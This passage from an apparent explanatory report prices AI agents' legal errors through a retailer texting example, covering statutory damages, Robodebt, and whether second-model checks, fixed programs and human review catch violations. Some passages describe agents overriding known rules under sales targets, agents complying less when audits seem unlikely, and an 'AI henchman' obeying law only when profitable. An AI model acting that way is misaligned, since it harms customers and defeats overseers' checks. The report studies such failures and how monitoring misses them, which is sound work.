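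The retailer may still owe damages for the texts under state law, because the Chicago decision leaves state claims untouched, according to American Legal Blogger's *Seventh Circuit Narrows Private TCPA Claims for Marketing Texts* (2026). Texas, for example, lets the recipient of an unlawful communication recover at least $500 per violation, and up to $1,500 if the sender acted knowingly, according to Texas Public Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 305.053*. The running example therefore assumes damages of $500 for every unlawful text, though some of the retailer's customers could claim less or nothing.

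Other laws count violations differently. The table shows what one legal mistake would cost if an agent repeated it 300 times, excluding any losses the victims could prove.

| Law | What it charges for | Amount | 300 repetitions of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA, recorded calls | each call | at least $500 | at least $150,000 |
| US Copyright Act | each work infringed | usually $750 to $30,000 | $750 to $30,000, if the agent used the same picture every time |
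| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | each person who sues, or a class of people suing together | up to $1,000 a person; for a class, up to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less | about $50,000 in a class action against a collector worth $5 million |
| GDPR | the infringement as a whole | the regulator decides, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the gravest infringements | probably one fine |

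The GDPR entry is based on Article 83, *General conditions for imposing administrative fines*. Its third paragraph says that when an organization breaks several provisions through "the same or linked processing operations", the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the gravest infringement. The UK kept this wording after leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the ICO, can impose separate fines for separate forms of conduct, as its *Approach where there is more than one infringement* explains. EU regulators also begin by identifying which operations belong together, according to guidelines from the EDPB, the board that coordinates them.

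Suppose the retailer's agent misread one consent rule and sent 300 texts to European customers. A regulator would probably treat the texts as one course of conduct and consider the number of customers when judging its seriousness. Unrelated mistakes in marketing and in recruitment could bring two fines. Under the TCPA, by contrast, each text would count as a separate violation, even if one mistake caused all 300.

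### When the total becomes too large

The best-known example of a repeated error under the TCPA involves ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products through members who recruited other members. Its enrollment forms asked for a phone number. Until October 2013, giving a number was enough to consent to related marketing calls. A new FCC rule then required a written disclosure that the customer was agreeing to automated or recorded marketing calls. None of ViSalus's forms contained one, but the company kept calling lapsed members with recorded offers, using a system that could place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button.

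In 2019 a jury found that 1,850,440 of the calls were unlawful. At the minimum of $500 per call, the damages came to $925,220,000 (*Wakefield v. ViSalus*, Ninth Circuit, 2022). The trial judge thought the minimum was a sufficient deterrent and declined to award more, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *ViSalus to Pay $925 Million Award for Alleged TCPA Violations* (2020). The class had about 800,000 members, so the award averaged a little over $1,100 per member.

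The same calls might have cost ViSalus far less, depending on events that an estimate of its violation rate could not have predicted. The FCC had already excused nine other companies from the new rule for past calls, and ViSalus had asked for the same treatment. But ViSalus didn't claim consent as a defense when it answered the lawsuit, and later told the court it wasn't relying on that defense. The FCC excused it nearly two months after the verdict, and both courts refused to take this into account.

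The Ninth Circuit questioned the size of the total. It accepted that $500 for one call is constitutional, but reasoned that a large enough total can far exceed what is needed to compensate people for losses that are hard to measure or to discourage further violations, which are the purposes of statutory damages. Such a total violates due process if it is "wholly disproportioned" to the offense and "obviously unreasonable", a test from a 1919 case about railroad fares. Judges should consider, among other factors, how culpable the defendant was and whether the violations were merely technical. The court expected totals to fail the test "only very rarely", because Congress could have capped the damages and chose not to.

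The case went back to the trial court, which in February 2024 postponed the constitutional question until class members had filed their claims. The court thought the claims were unlikely to raise a constitutional problem if 15% or fewer of the members filed. In *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, Klotz (2024) objects that the court never explained why $139 million, 15% of the award, would be acceptable.

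Other judges have cut awards sharply. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit approved reducing a $1.6 billion TCPA award to $32 million, or $10 a call. Buyers of a drink called Joint Juice sought $550 a sale, or $91 million in total, and the trial judge allowed $50 a sale. The Ninth Circuit told the judge to reconsider in light of the ViSalus ruling, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024). The retailer shouldn't count on a similar reduction, since even its worst month would cost only $150,000.

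ViSalus filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. The verdict probably doesn't fully explain its decline, although TCPAWorld's *Visalus Declares Bankruptcy* (2024) describes a healthy company that the verdict destroyed. Its owners had sold it around the time of the judgment and it had shrunk to a small online shop, according to BehindMLM's *Visalus ordered to pay $638,125 in robocall fraud legal costs*. ViSalus said it couldn't pay even that $638,125, which covered only notifying class members and processing their claims, so the people it called may receive very little. Bankruptcy also limits what a firm can lose, so a firm with few assets has less reason to fear large statutory damages.

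### Mistakes about the law

Under a strict-liability statute, the retailer owes damages for an unlawful text even if its agent made an honest mistake. Other statutes excuse some mistakes, but often only mistakes of fact. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act excuses an unintentional violation that resulted from a "bona fide error" despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. In *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer* (2010), the defendant, a law firm, had told a debtor that she must dispute a debt in writing, which the Act doesn't require. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the bona fide error defense does not cover mistakes about what the Act requires, and invoked the maxim that ignorance of the law excuses nobody, according to Troutman's 2010 summary of the ruling.

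The operator of a debt-collection agent might have a defense if the agent demanded too much because a clerk had recorded a payment late, but it would have none if the agent misread the Act, however carefully the operator had built the agent's retrieval system.

A reasonable mistake about the law can still reduce what a violation costs. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to notify customers who pay more because of their credit reports. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), Safeco argued that this duty didn't apply to first-time applicants, since they had no earlier price to compare with. The Supreme Court disagreed, but it found the statute unclear and Safeco's reading not objectively unreasonable. The violation was therefore not willful, so Safeco didn't owe statutory damages, which the Act allows only for willful violations.

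The retailer could use a similar argument against tripled damages for texting a customer at 9:30 pm if the customer had consented in writing, because it is unsettled whether quiet hours apply to such customers. It would have no plausible reading to rely on if it applied the narrow opt-out rule for payment reminders to marketing texts, because the FCC's rule for marketing texts is clear. Either text could cost the retailer $500 even without tripling.

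Courts disagree about what makes a TCPA violation "willful and knowing", as the law firm Burr & Forman notes. Some require only that the sender meant to send the message, while others require that it knew or should have known the message was unlawful. Other statutes depend on what the defendant actually believed. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, is one of them. If an agent's trace contains the words "this is probably not allowed", a claimant's lawyer will want to show them to the court, although it is not settled whether an agent's reasoning counts as its operator's knowledge.

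It is much harder to claim an honest mistake after a warning. Suppose the retailer's agent starts ignoring one of its twenty rules in January and so sends about 3.5 unlawful texts a month. A customer complains at the end of February. If the retailer fixes the agent immediately, it owes about $3,450. If it does nothing until the end of December, it owes $20,700 at the ordinary rate, and up to $55,200 if a court triples the damages for the ten months after the complaint.

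Repeated errors can therefore cost more than the same number of independent ones. A complaint about a misread rule puts the retailer on notice about every later text sent under that rule, while a complaint about an independent error gives it little warning of the next. Regulators setting a fine under Article 83 of the GDPR also consider whether the organization complied with earlier orders on the same subject.

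### Who pays

An AI agent owns nothing, so a claimant needs a person or company to sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after traveling. When Air Canada refused the discount, he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

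The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information, but an agent can also take unlawful action itself. Marketing law leads to the same result more directly. The TCPA's do-not-call provision applies to calls "by or on behalf of" a company, and the ViSalus class included people who received calls made on its behalf. If the retailer's agent sends an unlawful text, the retailer is in much the same position as a company whose call center called the wrong person. The Texas statute allows suits against "the person who originates the communication", so the retailer's liability is more open to dispute when another firm runs the agent.

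The company that sells the software may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening tools, which many employers use, had discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent by performing a hiring task they had delegated to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over forty to join the age-discrimination claim, which shows that an error in one vendor's product could lead to a single case covering many of its customers' decisions. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

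A deployer can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. The retailer should therefore assume it will bear most of the cost.

### One wrong premise applied to 433,000 people

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed calculations and no language model, shows what a repeated legal error can cost when no statute sets an amount per violation. Under Australian welfare law, many benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. To find people it had overpaid, the government had long compared the earnings recipients reported with annual income figures from the tax office, and in 2015 it began to automate the process.

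When the two sources disagreed, the system asked the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes for wages earned years earlier. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, it divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed. She would then have to prove she didn't owe the money.

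Averaging gave roughly the right answer for people with steady earnings, so a reviewer who sampled their cases could have concluded that the system worked. But the government had no legal power to base a debt on averages alone. Robodebt was the kind of permissive error a public agency makes when it relies on authority it doesn't have. Automation multiplied the error, because the system started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly the number of mismatches government staff had previously examined by hand in a year.

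In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the government's social services department advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal set aside individual debts for lack of a legal basis. The government neither appealed those decisions nor applied them to anyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court, and then stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

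When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government repaid the roughly A$750 million it had collected, canceled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after a royal commission set out how much officials had known, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Together, the two payments equal about a third of the amount it had originally claimed. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

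Michigan made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Between 2013 and 2015 it used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud, sometimes because the system had spread their earnings evenly over weeks in which they hadn't worked. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations generated without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. By then it had seized wages and tax refunds and charged penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment. In 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement.

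### The price of the running example

The retailer's expected damages are the number of unlawful texts times $500. The table assumes that every recipient files a claim. Its last column also assumes that the court triples the damages.

| Month | Unlawful texts | At $500 | At $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 15 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| twice the average | 30 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| every text unlawful | 300 | $150,000 | $450,000 |

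The expected damages are $90,000 a year, or $7,500 a month. A 5% chance of $150,000 in damages in a given month has the same expected cost, but a retailer that could easily pay $7,500 every month might still struggle to pay $150,000 at once.

The price can also be used to value improvements to the agent. Halving the wrong-permission rate prevents 2.7 unlawful texts and saves $1,350 in expected damages a month. If a better retrieval system costs more than that, the savings in damages alone don't justify it. This calculation leaves out the retailer's own legal fees, damage to its reputation and any harm to customers above $500.

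### The chance of being caught

Few people who receive an unlawful text will sue, so the retailer will usually pay much less than the table shows. The expected cost is the number of violations times the price of each times the chance that a violation leads to payment. If that chance is 2%, the 15 texts cost the retailer an average of $150 a month, or $10 each. An agent that cared only about profit would then send any unlawful text that earned more than $10.

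O'Keefe and colleagues' "AI henchman" would do the same, since it obeys the law only when obeying is advantageous. An agent meant to follow the law has to ignore the 2%, because the customer's right not to receive the text doesn't depend on whether she sues. The discount would also defeat part of the penalty's purpose. Legislators often set penalties above the harm from a single violation because they expect most violations to go unpunished. In the 1919 railroad case, the Supreme Court upheld damages far above the passengers' losses partly because of the "numberless opportunities for committing the offense".

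Even as a forecast of cost, the 2% can be misleading if the retailer applies it to each text separately. An agent's log records every message it sends, so a lawyer who obtains it in a lawsuit over one text can find all the others. Federal law generally allows four years to bring a TCPA claim, and the agent would send about 720 unlawful texts in that time, with damages of $360,000. A 2% chance of one class action covering all 720 has an expected cost of $7,200, the same as a separate 2% chance of paying for each text. But with separate claims, the retailer would pay for about 14 texts and could plan for that, whereas a class action would cost it either nothing or up to $360,000.

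The retailer can still use the chance of a lawsuit to decide how much insurance to buy or how much money to set aside. It should keep that figure out of the agent's instructions, because some of the purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested complied far less when told audits were unlikely. A retailer that gave its agent similar information would also create written evidence that it knew the texts might be unlawful.

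## Checking an action a second time

The retailer could reduce its exposure by having each text checked again before the agent sends it. It could ask the same model several times and take a majority vote, have the model criticize the text it has proposed, or give the check to a different model or a fixed program. The value of any of these depends mainly on one number, c. This is the chance that the second check also passes an unlawful text, given that the agent has already decided to send it:

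remaining violations = violations × c

If the agent and the checker each miss 10% of unlawful texts, and their misses are independent, c is 10% and only 1% of unlawful texts get past both. If instead half of each one's misses are texts that every checker would miss, that 5% of unlawful texts gets through however many checks the retailer adds. A second check then leaves 5.3%, so c for that check is 53%, and a third leaves 5.0%.

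Some studies report the correlation ρ between two checkers' errors instead of c. If both have the same miss rate m, then

c = m + ρ(1 − m)

With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, c is 55%. Checkers also object to some lawful texts, and these false alarms lose the retailer sales or take up staff time.

### Majority votes

To take a vote, the retailer's software gives the model the proposed text, the customer's record and the relevant rules, and asks whether sending the text would be lawful. It repeats the question in five new sessions and follows the most common answer. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

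Taking a majority vote across several sessions reduces errors that vary between sessions, but it does little for texts the model misses in most sessions because it misreads the rule behind them. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of missing each unlawful text in any one session. A majority vote of five sessions then misses only 0.9% of them. But the average miss rate would also be 10% if the model missed a tenth of the unlawful texts 82% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. Five votes would then lower the miss rate only to 9.6%.

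When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more answers makes the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a single answer with the majority of 64 answers and found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), eight models answered questions from the US law school admission test five times each, and taking the majority made no meaningful difference. That test measures reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. The strongest models also had few errors to correct, since they got 97% to 99% right the first time.

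The retailer could instead hold back a text if any one session objects. If each of three sessions independently misses 10% of unlawful texts, this rule would let through 0.1% of them, compared with 2.8% under a majority vote. But if each session also objects to 5% of lawful texts, the stricter rule would hold back about 33 of the 231 lawful texts a month, compared with about 2 under a majority vote.

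### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes just over a million moves, and their system made no mistakes. It handled each move in separate model calls, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as a formatting error, and kept asking until one answer led every other by a set number of votes.

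If the model gives the right move with probability p, and all its errors fall on a single wrong move, the chance that the right move wins is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With p at 99% and a lead of four votes, a wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions, so the whole puzzle comes out right about 99% of the time. With p at 40%, the right move wins only about one time in six, and a larger lead makes that worse.

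Meyerson and colleagues say each step has to be small enough that the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. The puzzle fits this condition because its rules never change, each call needs only the current position, and software can compare two proposed moves exactly.

Legal questions often don't meet this condition. Without retrieval, GPT-5.1 correctly answered only 40% of Prior and colleagues' questions on amended statutes, so a vote would probably have reinforced answers based on the repealed rules. Other questions, such as whether people can sue over texts under the TCPA's do-not-call provisions, have no settled answer.

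Parts of the retailer's check do resemble the puzzle, such as looking up whether a number is on the opt-out list or what time it is where the customer lives. A model rarely gets these wrong, and the retailer doesn't need a model for them.

### Self-criticism

In self-criticism, the agent drafts a text and explains why sending it is allowed. A second prompt then gives the same model the draft and the explanation and asks it to look for legal faults. If the model finds one, the agent revises or drops the text.

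The critic probably applies the same interpretation of the law as the agent. If the model misinterprets the opt-out rule, the critic won't flag a text that the rule forbids. The closest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, in some cases especially those from the grader's own company. If a model graded itself this way and answered consistently, it would get a perfect score.

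Self-criticism can still prevent many violations, because 9.6 of the retailer's 15 a month come from texts the agent never checked or rules it knew and overrode. Suppose the critic looks up the law for every text and misses just under 9% of these 9.6, the miss rate in the running example. In the other 5.4, the agent wrongly concluded that the text was allowed. If the critic repeats 90% of those mistakes, about 5.7 violations a month would remain. Nearly all of the improvement would come from making the model consider the law before every text.

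This calculation assumes that the critic doesn't override rules itself, so the retailer should leave sales targets and deadlines out of its prompt.

### How often different models share an error

A different model might correctly read a rule that the first one misread. The main figure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the most relevant source on this, is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, this was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The retailer instead needs c, which is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the published measure would be 100% for any pair of models.

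An appendix allows a rough estimate of c. It reports that two average models from different companies give the same answer in about 24% of cases where at least one of them is wrong. If the two are equally accurate, the 60% and the 24% together imply that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong about 57% of the time and gives the same wrong answer about 34% of the time. The 34% would apply to a checker that objects whenever its answer differs from the agent's, and the 57% is closer to a yes/no check on whether a text is lawful. These figures come from general-knowledge questions and models that are now old.

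Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It would be a mistake to put the average of 0.77 into the formula above, which would give a c of 79% at a 10% miss rate, because some of the correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if nobody could have done better. A legal question with a settled answer isn't unpredictable in that way.

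Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the idea that models agree more than they should. They reanalyzed the two sets of test results used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, allowing some questions to be harder than others for every model. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The result also depended on which models they included. OpenAI's models, analyzed alone, seemed to err independently, because the analysis treated whatever they all got wrong as a hard question. Adding other companies' models made the correlation reappear. Jo and colleagues can't tell from the data which account is right.

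The retailer's estimate of c doesn't depend on settling this. The model described earlier misses a tenth of unlawful texts 82% of the time and the others 2% of the time. If a second model finds the same texts equally hard, and the two models' errors are independent once difficulty is taken into account, the second model still misses 68% of the texts the first one missed, compared with 10% of all unlawful texts. The reason for the shared errors matters more when choosing a remedy. If the rule itself is hard to read, rewriting it in plain terms for the model may help more than buying a second model.

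More recent work on models that grade other models' output gives similar values for c. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among the most accurate judges it tested. These judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. If the judges were about equally accurate, these figures imply that each was wrong about 8% of the time and that c was about 59%. Of the combinations tested, a mix of leading and open-weight models gave the most accurate majority vote, so a somewhat weaker checker can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes.

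Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced an auditor from the Qwen family with one from the Gemma family and found no clear gain in accuracy or independence. The errors of the larger Qwen and Gemma models were more similar than those of any other pair of different models, while a smaller Qwen model made more distinct errors.

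Adding more models has the same limit. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors. If the judges had erred independently, fewer than one such item would be expected. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about consensus between models, but it also treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition.

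### Tests on legal decisions

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured nearly the quantity that the retailer needs. The test gave models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and asked them to choose that case's holding from five options. In 31% of the passages, Demir replaced the right option with a holding from another case, so the correct response was "none of these". The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a second model agreed. This checker, made by Perplexity, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

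Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, so the checker passed about 51% of the first model's errors. The checker added about 1% to the cost. Choosing a holding is a different task from deciding whether a text is lawful, so the retailer can't simply adopt the 51%. But that figure was measured directly on legal material with recent models, and it is close to the rough estimates above.

The share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir counts all of these as unnecessary reviews, which overstates the false alarms because Gemini had chosen a wrong holding in some of them. Even on Demir's count, the second check is worthwhile once a wrong citation costs about 1.1 times as much as a review. When a wrong citation costs ten times as much as a review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person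 and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested voting by different models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is again conditional on both being wrong, so it is not c. The vote gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%, so a smaller panel of strong models might have done better.

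In their results, at least one of the other 14 models was right on 24 of the 29 questions that Gemini missed, so letting any model object would have challenged most of Gemini's errors. But the same rule would also have challenged 181 of its 276 correct answers, because all 15 models were right on only 95 questions.

A compromise is to treat the two kinds of error differently. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tried four ways of combining models that graded legal answers. The best method assigned a red label if any one model did, and otherwise followed the majority. The retailer could similarly let one objection block a text under the rules that are most dangerous to break, and require a majority for the rest.

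### What the checker has to read

A checker may also fail because it has too much to read. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 records of agents at work, then asked 20 models to judge the same steps. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps. It found the first error, or recognized that there was none, in 65.8% of records. These scores count missed errors and false alarms together, so they don't give c.

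In the study by Fan and colleagues, the models tended to call steps correct and overlooked policy breaches, especially small ones or ones buried in long texts. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. In the customer-service records, the agents' first mistakes tended to come late and were often policy breaches, so a checker that loses track of a long record is likely to miss them. Some models also marked correct steps as wrong because they applied a rule that didn't exist.

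The retailer should therefore give the checker only the proposed text, the customer's record and the rules. The record has to include a count of what other agents have already sent to this customer, or the checker can't apply a limit on totals. The retailer should leave out the rest of the agent's session, including its argument for sending the text, which might persuade the checker to repeat the agent's mistake.

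### Fixed programs

A fixed program does the same thing every time. Before the messaging tool sends a text, the program looks up the customer's consent, works out the local time and blocks the text if either breaks a rule. For a rule the program applies correctly, c is zero, regardless of what the agent thought the rule said or any sales targets and deadlines.

A checking program's mistakes are perfectly correlated. If a programmer enters the wrong closing hour for a state, the program will pass every text sent there in the forbidden period. But a lawyer can read the program once and test it with a few texts timed before and after the limit, which is much easier than testing a model whose answers vary. Someone also has to update the program when the law changes.

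Some errors get past both the program and the agent because both rely on the same data. If a customer opted out by telephone and nobody recorded it, every check will approve a text message to that customer. Some rules also require judgment, such as whether a parcel notice with a discount code counts as marketing. The program could block all such notices, which would cause some false alarms, or leave the decision to a model.

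### Second checks in the running example

The table applies these procedures to the retailer's 15 violations a month. It assumes that half of the agent's wrong permissions are misreadings that voting can't remove, and that voting removes the rest. The critic and the second model look up the law for every text. Both miss just under 9% of the unchecked and overridden violations. The critic repeats 90% of the wrong permissions, and the second model repeats 60%. The program covers 16 of the 20 rules.

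| Second check | Unchecked | Wrongly permitted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 15 |
| vote on the agent's legal answers | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| same model criticizes every text | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| different model checks every text | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| different model, if its errors were independent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| fixed program for 16 rules | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
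| fixed program, then a different model | 0.1 | 0.6 | under 0.1 | 0.8 |

Voting reduces violations the least because it applies only to texts for which the agent has already asked the legal question. The figure in the last row is probably too low, since the four rules that the retailer can't turn into a program are likely to be the ones that models find hardest. After a check by a different model, about 80% of the remaining violations are actions that both models wrongly permitted. These tend to involve the same few rules, so the monthly total would be lower but still uneven.

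The retailer should test its checker on the agent's own mistakes, which are the roughly 109 of its 500 unlawful test texts that the agent would send. On the table's assumptions, the checker would pass about 30 of these, so c would be 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 37%. This interval corresponds to between 3 and 5.5 remaining violations a month. If the retailer tested the checker on all 500 texts instead, it would find a miss rate of 9% and expect only 1.3 violations a month.

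The retailer also has to count the lawful texts that the checker blocks by mistake. If the second model blocks 10% of lawful texts, it blocks roughly two for each violation it prevents (23 lawful texts and about 11 violations a month). At $500 a violation, the check saves money as long as blocking a lawful text costs less than about $240. If only 2% of violations lead to payment, that limit falls to less than $5, and a retailer that considered only its own costs might well switch the checker off.

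## Sending actions to a human

The retailer could have a person decide on some texts before the agent sends them. This is escalation, and its effect depends on two shares:

violations left = violations before × (1 − share recognized × share caught)

The share recognized is the share of violations that the system identifies as raising a legal question and sends to a reviewer. The share caught is the share of those that the reviewer stops. If the system recognizes 80% of the retailer's 15 unlawful texts a month and the reviewer stops 90% of those, 4.2 violations a month remain. The reviewer approved 1.2 of these and never saw the other 3, so even a perfect reviewer would leave 3. If the reviewer caught less than 75%, most of the remaining violations would be texts that a person had read and approved.

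### Choosing what to escalate

A firm can choose which actions to escalate by the type of tool the agent uses. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks some actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Escalating everything from the retailer's messaging tool would put every violation in the example in front of a reviewer. But because the tool also sends parcel notices, the reviewer would have to read 100 messages for each unlawful one.

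A legal trigger list is more selective. A lawyer writes down what makes a text worth reviewing, such as a discount code, a past opt-out on any channel or a sending time close to quiet hours. The list leaves out any rule the lawyer overlooks, and even government specialists overlook some. People also disagree about when a rule applies. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three of the authors and a language model separately judged 75 items against EU and US regulations. The model differed from the most common human answer on 18 items. On 12 of these, the human answer was that the regulation didn't apply, while the model found an unmet obligation. After the people wrote conditions for when each regulation applies, the disagreements fell to nine. The retailer's list should therefore define terms such as "marketing" as well as name the rules.

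The agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this and penalizes agents for asking too little or asking irrelevant questions. Doubt would be a weak trigger for the retailer, though, because only 5.4 of its 15 violations are wrong permissions. If the agent doubted all of those and nothing else, the share of violations recognized would be 36%.

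*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) presents a test harness for whether an agent acts or escalates. Each task concerns UK financial regulation and is labeled for whether the agent should escalate it. Sarkar first ran a weak agent that never escalated correctly, then added a fixed program that blocks answers without a citation and forces escalation. With the program, the system escalated 67% of the tasks it should have, up from 0%, and unsafe actions fell from 33% to 8%. But the run had only 12 tasks, and about three called for escalation, so the 67% probably means two out of three.

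Sarkar also ran a small language model twice on the same eight tasks with the same settings. The share escalated correctly was 100% in one run and 50% in the other, a difference of about one task. Sarkar treats this instability as the main finding. The labels were Sarkar's own, written from templates without a compliance expert. The fixed program never intervened in these two runs, because the model cited a provision in every answer. Similarly, a retailer that escalated only texts for which its agent cited no rule would miss those for which the agent cited the wrong rule.

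Reviewing a random sample prevents few violations, but it lets the retailer estimate the share recognized. Suppose its trigger list selects 100 of the 300 texts and misses 3 violations among the other 200. A careful reviewer who read a random 20 of those 200 each month would find at least one violation in about 27% of months. Over a year, the reviewer would find between three and four on average, enough to show that the list misses violations but too few to estimate the share precisely.

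### Reviewers who trust the agent too much

The 90% in the example may be too high because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when one has evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale while showing them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

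*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The retailer's agent is wrong far less often, so its reviewer might trust it even more.

An agent that wrongly calls a text lawful is like an AI system that misses a tumor. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. If the retailer's reviewer caught only 39% of the unlawful texts, 10.3 violations a month would remain instead of 4.2.

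Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course. Physicians who could consult error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Since the other three cases had no errors, the drop on the flawed ones was probably about twice the overall drop of 11.6 points.

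Other studies are less discouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. The 9% is a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, so the public followed more than 9% of the wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists spotted most of the false statements by the model they were overseeing.

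The retailer should therefore choose a reviewer who knows marketing law and has experience with such texts. The reviewer should not be the campaign manager, who has a sales target to meet.

A reviewer also needs enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. A prompt that reads "send campaign 14" would be just as unhelpful to the retailer's reviewer, who needs to see the message, the customer's local time, the dated consent record and the rule.

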